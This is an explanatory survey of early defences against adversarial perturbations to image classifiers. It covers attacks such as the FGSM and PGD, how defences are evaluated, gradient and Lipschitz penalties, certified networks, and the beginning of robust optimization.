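# Early defences against adversarial perturbations: regularization, robust optimization, foveation, distillation and activation functions

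## Adversarial perturbations and how a defence is tested

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier get the input wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the change is too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier is a neural network that labels the unchanged photograph correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in networks that recognise images, and from 2014 on other researchers proposed defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that later work had quickly shown most defence papers to be incorrect, and they blamed much of this on how hard it is to test a defence properly.

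### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. This loss is about 0.01 when the correct class gets a probability of 0.99 and about 4.6 when it gets 0.01.

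An attacker changes x to x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and leaves θ unchanged. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms commonly used to measure how small δ is. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel.

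These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing one pixel from black to mid-grey gives an L0 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 norm of 784, an L2 norm of 0.28 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Carlini and Wagner point out that no norm matches human perception perfectly. A defence that works against perturbations limited by one norm may also fail against those limited by another.

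A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For example, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence, while a black-box attacker has no access to the parameters and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker because security should not depend on hiding how the system works, a principle that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They concede that real attackers are seldom limited to small changes in a norm, but argue that a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly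 fail against more realistic threats too.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most experiments use holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

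### Why small changes suffice

A network that does well on new photographs should be unaffected by changes too slight to alter what a photograph shows. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found changes that people could not see but that made a network label a picture of a vehicle as an ostrich.

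Early guesses at the cause pointed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by too little regularization (constraints in training that discourage overfitting). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse: the networks are too linear. Their argument starts from the simplest classifier there is, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

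score = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation δ shifts this score by w · δ. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε raises the score the most by setting δ = ε · sign(w), which adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. These changes all raise the score, by a total of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

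Suppose the image has 1,000 pixels, each weight has size 0.1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so the attacker can move the score by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, so this can take an input from 62% in favour of a class (a score of 0.5) to 38% (a score of −0.5). If each pixel were instead raised or lowered by 0.01 at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel, and it would typically move by only about 0.03.

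As the number of pixels grows, the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays the same but the shift in the score, εmn, increases. The shift would not increase if the weights shrank in proportion as the image got larger. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as the generally accepted one and offered another, based on the tilt of the boundary between classes.

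Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose units that behave almost linearly, because such units are easier to train. Over a short distance one can therefore approximate the loss by a straight line:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The gradient ∇ₓJ records how fast the loss rises with each pixel, and it takes the place that w had in the linear classifier. The best perturbation follows by the same reasoning:

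δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input component by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. It requires one backward pass through the network. In practice, the attacker also clips the result to keep every pixel in the valid range.

FGSM needs no approximation for logistic regression, whose score is linear in the input, so it finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.1, the error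 rate was 87.15%.

The fact that such a crude method works at all is good evidence that deep networks are close enough to linear for a linear attack, but it does not prove that linearity is the whole cause. On adversarial inputs that fooled both the deep network and a shallow linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which suggests that much of the deep network's error comes from linear behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis left some of the mistakes unexplained.

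### The standard attacks

FGSM is fast but takes only one step. Other attacks use more computation to find a smaller perturbation, or a more effective one within a fixed size limit.

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used is named after L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm. The attacker picks a target class t and minimizes c‖δ‖₂² + J(θ, x + δ, t), a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and the loss for the target class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c to find the smallest perturbation that still succeeds.

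Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in much less time. Their attack approximates the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes, usually within three iterations. On one MNIST network it took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for L-BFGS and 20 milliseconds for FGSM.

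*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which keeps the L0 norm small instead. At each step the attacker computes the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each pixel, and alters the pair of pixels that best raises the target class's output while lowering the others. On MNIST the attack succeeded 97% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

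For a fixed budget the usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small steps of the FGSM kind,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π brings any point that has left the allowed set back into it. Several runs from different starting points lower the risk that a single run gets stuck.

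In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence. It runs a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

### Two ways of scoring a defence

Some of these attacks work within a budget and either succeed or fail, while others return a distance. Each kind has its own way of scoring a defence.

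Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack makes the most damaging change it can find within the budget. With a budget of zero, this equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test inputs. An alternative score is the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, averaged over the test set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this score, after dividing each perturbation's length by the length of the image. They got 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, which means that a perturbation about one five-hundredth the length of the image was enough, on average, to change the answer.

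A defence can do well on one score and poorly on the other. The table below gives invented figures for five test images and two defences. Each image's entry is the size of the smallest L-infinity perturbation that fools the model.

| | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Image 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Image 3 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Image 4 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
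| Image 5 | 0.010 | 0.440 | 0.035 |
| Average smallest perturbation | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Defence A's average is more than three times defence B's, but a single image accounts for most of it. At a budget of 0.03, an attacker defeats A on four images out of five and B on only one. The median, which Carlini and colleagues mention as an alternative to the average, would put B ahead (0.035 against 0.020). Robust accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on the budget the tester chooses. At ε = 0.04, B's robust accuracy falls to 0% and A's stays at 20%.

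As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy over a range of budgets, up to the point where the attack always succeeds. The height of the resulting curve at a given ε is the robust accuracy there, and the area under the curve equals the average smallest perturbation, provided that inputs the model gets wrong without any attack count as zero.

Both scores depend on the strength of the attack used to measure them. A weak attack misses perturbations that exist, so any error makes the robust accuracy too high or the distance too long. For the same GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.047 with FGSM, about 25 times the figure from DeepFool. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM inputs and measured its robustness with both attacks during this training. The FGSM measurements overstated the effect of the training and missed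 a loss of robustness in the first round that the DeepFool measurements revealed.

### Replayed inputs, fresh inputs and adaptive attacks

"Accuracy on adversarial inputs" can also mean different things depending on how the tester made the inputs, and early papers often did not distinguish between these cases.

The easiest test for a defence to pass is replay, in which the tester makes adversarial inputs against an undefended network and feeds them to the defended one. Many adversarial inputs transfer from one network to another, but many do not, even when neither network has a defence. Szegedy and colleagues made inputs that fooled one MNIST network every time and tried them on a second network with the same architecture, trained on different data. These inputs fooled the second network 5.9% of the time, while inputs made for it directly fooled it 100% of the time. A replay test would therefore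 have measured about 94% robust accuracy for a network with no defence.

A stricter test runs a standard attack, such as FGSM or PGD, afresh against the defended model. The model then cannot benefit merely from differing from the network the attack was made for, though the result still depends on whether the attack suits the model. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM inputs, its error rate was 17.9% on fresh FGSM inputs made against it and slightly higher, at 19.6%, on inputs replayed from the original network. An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, so the single FGSM step must have missed some effective perturbations. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to look for this reversal, which can be a sign of gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not lead an attack to nearby adversarial inputs that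 exist.

The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, designed against the specific defence being tested. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixels, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Sometimes changing the loss function is enough to defeat the defence. Standard and adaptive tests can give very different results. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image with new attacks.

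Adaptive testing has since become the norm. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence paper included it in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common failing of these adaptive evaluations, they found, was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

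Researchers have attributed vulnerability to adversarial perturbations to six different faults, and each diagnosis led to its own defence. If the classifier's output changes too steeply with its input, training can penalize large gradients and weights. If the classifier never trains on worst-case perturbations, robust optimization adds them to training. If nothing keeps its outputs stable, the training objective can compare its outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. If the training labels give all the probability to one class, defensive distillation replaces them with softer labels. If the network processes the whole image at once, foveation gives it a selected region or an image that is sharp at only one point. If the network's units can respond without limit, new activation functions can replace the existing ones.

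## Making the classifier less sensitive: penalties on gradients and weights

A network can label a photograph correctly and confidently even when its class scores change steeply with small changes to the image. Training does not normally discourage this, because the loss depends on the scores at the training images, not on how steeply they change nearby. If this steepness is what makes small perturbations so effective, training should penalize it.

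### The worst-case rise in the loss

The form of the penalty follows from how much damage an attacker can do within a budget. Close to an image x, a perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly δ · g, where g is the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). If the norm of δ may not exceed ε, the largest possible rise is

ε‖g‖*,

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm of the gradient, meaning the largest value that δ · g can take when δ has norm 1. The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attacker. For an L-infinity budget it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, because the attacker can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. For an L2 budget it is the L2 norm again, because the best perturbation points straight along the gradient.

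Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient of the loss is (3, −4). With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker chooses δ = (0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of 7. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the best choice is δ = (0.06, −0.08), and the loss rises by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which is 0.1 times the L2 norm of 5.

Adding the worst-case rise to the loss gives the training objective J + λ‖g‖*, where λ sets the penalty's strength. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is nearly the same as a simple form of adversarial training that averages the loss on clean and perturbed inputs. The loss on perturbed inputs is higher by about ε‖g‖*, so the average is about J + (ε/2)‖g‖*. Training on FGSM inputs therefore amounts to penalizing the L1 norm of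 the gradient, as long as the straight-line approximation holds.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks. Gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and PGD training all gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The attack had an L-infinity budget of only 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and a linear approximation is most accurate over such short distances.

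The same analysis refines the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the typical size of the initial weights usually shrinks as 1/√n, so the effect grows only as √n. They proved that the L1 norm of the gradient grows at this rate at the start of training in many standard architectures. They found the same growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it.

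### The autoencoder and the Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to clean the adversarial inputs before turning to a penalty on steepness. They attacked four MNIST networks with a simplified version of the L-BFGS search, which fooled each network at least 99% of the time. Blurring the images helped somewhat. For the convolutional network, a strong blur cut the error rate on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8%, but it raised the error rate on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

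Gu and Rigazio got much better results with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. They trained it to turn adversarial images back into the originals and to leave clean images unchanged. It removed at least 90% of the adversarial errors, even when the adversarial images came from a different network than its training images did.

In this test, the attack targeted only the classifier. Gu and Rigazio then joined the autoencoder and the classifier into a single network and attacked that. The attack succeeded again, with smaller changes than before. For the convolutional network, the average distortion (a measure based on the squared pixel changes) fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They suggested that the autoencoder had its own blind spots because it was trained without regard to the classes. An attacker can pass gradients back through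 any such preprocessing step, so Gu and Rigazio concluded that training had to make the whole path from input to output less sensitive.

Their Deep Contractive Network does this by penalizing the Jacobian, the table of responses that JSMA uses. The ideal objective is

J + λ‖∂y/∂x‖,

where y stands for the network's outputs and the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Computing this for the whole network was too expensive, so Gu and Rigazio penalized each layer separately:

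J + λ₁‖∂h₁/∂x‖ + λ₂‖∂h₂/∂h₁‖ + … ,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers. The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so shrinking each factor tends to shrink the product. The substitute is also stricter than the ideal, since it penalizes a layer for amplifying differences that a later layer would discard. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what the network can learn.

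The table gives the average distortion the attack needed against each network in its original form, with the autoencoder in front, and with the layer-wise penalty.

| MNIST network | Original | With autoencoder | With penalty | Clean error, original → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% → 2.0% |
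| Autoencoder network, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% → 1.2% |

The penalty increased the distortion the attack needed by 8% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The attack still fooled every network on every image, which is unsurprising because the search had no fixed limit on the size of the changes. But the increase in distortion is too small to hinder an attacker much.

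The penalty was also not much better than adding random noise to the training images. For the network with two layers of 200 units, Gaussian noise at the input raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and noise at every layer raised it to 0.099. The penalty raised it to 0.102 with the same clean error as noise at every layer, so noise at every layer gave about four fifths of the penalty's benefit. Gu and Rigazio noted that training with very faint input noise is mathematically equivalent to the ideal Jacobian penalty, but they preferred the penalty because noise needs many more passes through the data to take effect. Using both the penalty and noise raised the distortion to 0.108.

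### Penalizing the input gradient

A penalty on the gradient of the loss is older than the discovery of adversarial perturbations. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data, under the name double backpropagation. In its modern form the objective is

J + λ‖∇ₓJ‖₂².

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A second round of backpropagation computes how the squared length of that gradient changes with the parameters, so that training can reduce that length.

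Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this penalty as a defence on MNIST and two other image datasets of digits and letters. The penalized networks kept much more of their accuracy than undefended ones on FGSM inputs made against other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in that training, and the gradient penalty was generally better beyond it. FGSM inputs made against the penalized networks fooled both those networks and the others equally well. The defence therefore succeeded mostly against replayed inputs, and Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen λ by its results on such inputs.

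The penalty also seemed to change more than whether replayed attacks succeeded. When JSMA was used to alter a digit until a penalized network classified it as another, the altered image often did look like the target digit. In a study, 11 participants also judged the penalized networks' mistakes to be more reasonable than those of other networks.

The gradient of the loss combines the responses of all the class scores into one list of numbers. A Jacobian penalty on the whole network keeps these responses separate and, as *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, suppresses every entry of the Jacobian, not only the row for the correct class. Computing the penalty exactly requires a separate backward pass for each class score, so the computation grows with the number of classes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*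 (2019) avoids this by random projection. Each training step draws a random vector v of length 1 with an entry for each class, combines the scores into the single number v · f(x), and computes the gradient of that number. On average, the squared length of this gradient equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian divided by the number of classes. On MNIST, a single random vector per step gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

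Double backpropagation is also slow on large networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) replaces it with a finite difference, taking a short step of length h along the gradient and dividing the change in the loss by h. This was roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Because the step has nonzero length, the estimate includes some of the loss's curvature as well as its slope, and this error helps robustness.

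### Limiting every layer

Gradient penalties measure steepness at particular images. One can instead limit it everywhere through the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant in the L2 norm is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. Five layers of norm 2 could thus amplify a perturbation by a factor of up to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, while five layers of norm 1 cannot amplify it at all. A perturbation of length 0.1 could move the scores by as much as 3.2 in the first network and by no more than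 0.1 in the second.

Szegedy and colleagues had already computed bounds of this kind, found them large, and suggested a penalty on them, but they did not test one. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned the idea into a training method. After each ordinary update, they adjust the weight matrix by

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is a small number. The effect is easiest to see on the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. Each singular value s becomes s + βs(1 − s²), so values below 1 grow, values above 1 shrink, and a value of exactly 1 stays put. Over many steps the matrix comes close to preserving lengths. Residual networks, which add the output of a layer to its input, need one more change, because a sum can double a perturbation even if each part leaves its size alone. Cisse and colleagues therefore replaced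 the sums with weighted averages.

On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a large residual network trained with the Parseval method kept 55.41% accuracy under FGSM perturbations one hundredth as long as the image, compared with 44.62% for an ordinary network. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images (80.72% against 79.70%). Adversarial training without the Parseval method reached 56.71% under the same attack, and the combination reached 58.86%. When the perturbations were a little over twice as long, however, the ordinary network with adversarial training kept 51.78% accuracy, compared with 41.19% for the Parseval network. FGSM is a single-step attack, so the accuracies under attack may be too high for any of the networks.

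The method also does not guarantee a strict Lipschitz limit for the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, that a single correction after each update makes the matrices preserve lengths only approximately.

Even when the norms of the layers are known exactly, their product is usually much larger than the true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first number in its input and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second, each layer has norm 2 and the bound is 4. But together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the input that each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which becomes less likely as layers are added. A network may therefore be far less sensitive than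 its bound, and penalizing the bound may restrict the network for no benefit.

### Guarantees around a single image

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pointed out a further weakness of a global Lipschitz constant. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions and change sharply between the classes. Its global constant would reflect only the sharp changes, even when it is used to assess an image far from any of them.

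They proposed a guarantee for each image instead. Let c be the class with the highest score at x, and j any other class. To change the answer to j, an attacker must close the gap f_c(x) − f_j(x). Within a distance R of x, the gap can shrink no faster than the largest value that the dual norm of its gradient, ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖*, takes in that region. If this largest value is G, then no perturbation smaller than both R and

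(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G

can change the answer to j. For example, if the gap is 2 and G is 5 within a distance of 0.5, the answer is safe up to a distance of 0.4. A smaller region may have a smaller G, but the guarantee cannot extend beyond the region, so one searches for the R that gives the best result and takes the smallest guarantee over all the other classes.

Hein and Andriushchenko could compute only an upper bound on G, and only for networks with one hidden layer and some simpler classifiers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these local guarantees were up to eight times larger than those from the global constant. The difference would presumably be greater in deep networks, where using the product of the layers' norms loosens the global guarantee further.

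The guarantee also suggests what to penalize. An attacker gains nothing by raising all the scores together, so only the differences between their gradients matter. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average of

‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖₂²

over all pairs of classes l and m and all training images xᵢ. On MNIST it improved both the guarantees and the smallest perturbations that an attack could find. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees were not significantly better than with other kinds of regularization. In a residual network with 32 layers, the smallest perturbations found on CIFAR-10 were two to three times larger than with standard regularization, though clean accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. No guarantee was available for a network of that depth, so this result depends on the strength of the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that, at high penalty strengths,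 gradient penalties on the loss gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

### Beyond infinitesimal changes

A gradient describes a function only very near a point, and these penalties constrain it only at the training images. If the loss near an image rises by 1,000 times the square of the distance from it, the gradient at the image is zero and so is the penalty, but at a distance of 0.03 the loss has risen by 0.9. Training could reduce the penalty by flattening the loss right around each training image and leaving it steep a little further out, which would result in gradient masking.

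Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that the curvature of the loss may matter more than its slope for finite changes, although the slope dominated in their experiments. They also found that the benefit did not carry over fully to new images. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images.

More recent evidence suggests the objection is correct in principle but less damaging than it once seemed. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a large image network on ImageNet with a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient, without adversarial inputs. The table compares this method with adversarial training under AutoAttack.

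| L-infinity budget | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The gap widens as the budget grows, which is expected if the penalty is most effective over short distances. But at 4/255 the penalty achieves more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain this accuracy.

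The success depends on smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a network with ReLU units, its clean accuracy fell sharply and its robust accuracy barely rose. With smooth units, the same architecture did about as well as with adversarial training. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps from one piece to the next, so the gradient can be small at an image but large in nearby pieces. This may partly explain why earlier researchers, who mostly used ReLU, thought gradient penalties were much worse than adversarial training.

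### Networks with built-in limits

A good score against AutoAttack is still not a proof. For that, the designer can build the network from layers that cannot amplify a distance, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever the training does. The scores then come with a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. In the L2 norm this distance is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

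The factor √2 appears because the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. With a gap of 2, the certified distance would be only 2 / (1.41 × 32) ≈ 0.04 for the five layers of norm 2, compared with 1.41 for the five layers of norm 1. The calculation needs only one ordinary pass through the network.

The gap between the scores is a poor measure of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified distance of about 0.24. Such a network also needs a loss that rewards large gaps, or its certified distances will be valid but close to zero.

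One way to enforce the limit is to compute each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always yields an allowed matrix. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and uses an optimizer that keeps them orthogonal at every update. The network's other operations, which shift features across the image or take absolute values, cannot increase the distance between two inputs either. Because almost every operation preserves lengths, the product of the layers' constants is no longer a gross overestimate of the whole network's constant.

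The score for these networks is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies at a given distance. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy against every possible attack within that distance. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading network of this type from 2025, at an L2 distance of 36/255.

| Test | BRONet: clean | BRONet: certified | LipNeXt: clean | LipNeXt: certified |
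|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra computer-generated training images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

These guarantees cover very small changes. An L2 distance of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations more than twelve times as long in L2 distance. At an L2 distance of 108/255, the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet at a distance of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which certifies 22.4% of images and has a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The built-in limit lowers accuracy on ImageNet even at the smaller distance. LipNeXt reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% with two billion parameters, while the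 ordinary network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used as a baseline reached 84.19%.

A certificate can also be wrong because of flaws in the program that computes it. A common method for estimating the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier rated a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 distance of 1.58, although there were many adversarial inputs within that distance.

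Rounding causes a similar problem, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that allows for rounding errors. The certifier lowered certified accuracy only slightly on every model tested except the CIFAR-10 model, where measurements taken before deployment recovered most of the loss.

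Transformers, used in many of today's image and language models, are harder to certify. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so they can amplify a change in the input without limit. Designers can replace attention with variants that have a limit, but Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows other design ideas from transformers but omits attention.

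## Training on the worst case: robust optimization

Ordinary training minimizes the loss only on the unaltered training images, so a network can reach a very low training loss and still misclassify every slightly altered copy of them. Gradient penalties address this indirectly, by reducing the steepness of the loss at each image. Robust optimization is more direct because it minimizes the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget.

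### Optimization with uncertain data

The idea comes from robust optimization, which looks for solutions that remain good when the data behind them are slightly wrong. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. For example, a planner might choose production quantities that minimize cost under certain constraints, with both the costs and the constraints based on imprecise measurements. If a measurement is slightly off, the plan that looked cheapest may be expensive or impossible to carry out. In robust optimization, the planner first defines an uncertainty set, which contains every value the data might really have, and then picks the plan whose worst result over that set is best.

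For linear regression, this approach leads to two methods that statisticians already used for other reasons. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, describe the robust version as a minimum over a maximum. With the ordinary length as the measure of error, it is

min over w of ( max over Δ in U of ‖(X + Δ)w − y‖₂ ),

where X is a table with one row of inputs per example, y is the list of correct outputs, w is the list of coefficients, and Δ is an unknown error in the table that may take any value in the uncertainty set U.

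Let U contain every Δ whose squared entries add up to at most γ². Such an error changes the predictions by Δw, a vector whose length is at most γ‖w‖₂, and it does the most harm when it points the same way as the errors the model already makes. The maximum is therefore

‖Xw − y‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂.

This is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, except that ridge regression usually squares both terms. If U instead allows each column of the table to change by a length of up to ρ, the penalty becomes ρ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), as in the lasso, a method known for setting many coefficients to exactly zero.

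For example, suppose the coefficients (3, 4) give a prediction that is 1 too high for a single observation. With γ = 0.1, the worst error in the inputs is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the prediction error to 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. With ρ = 0.1, the worst error in the inputs is (0.1, 0.1), which raises the prediction error to 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.7. Deep networks have no such formula for the maximum, so one has to search for it.

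### The min-max objective

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied robust optimization to neural networks. Each training image xᵢ gets its own uncertainty set Uᵢ, usually all the points within a distance r of it in some norm. Their objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over x̃ᵢ in Uᵢ of J(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) ).

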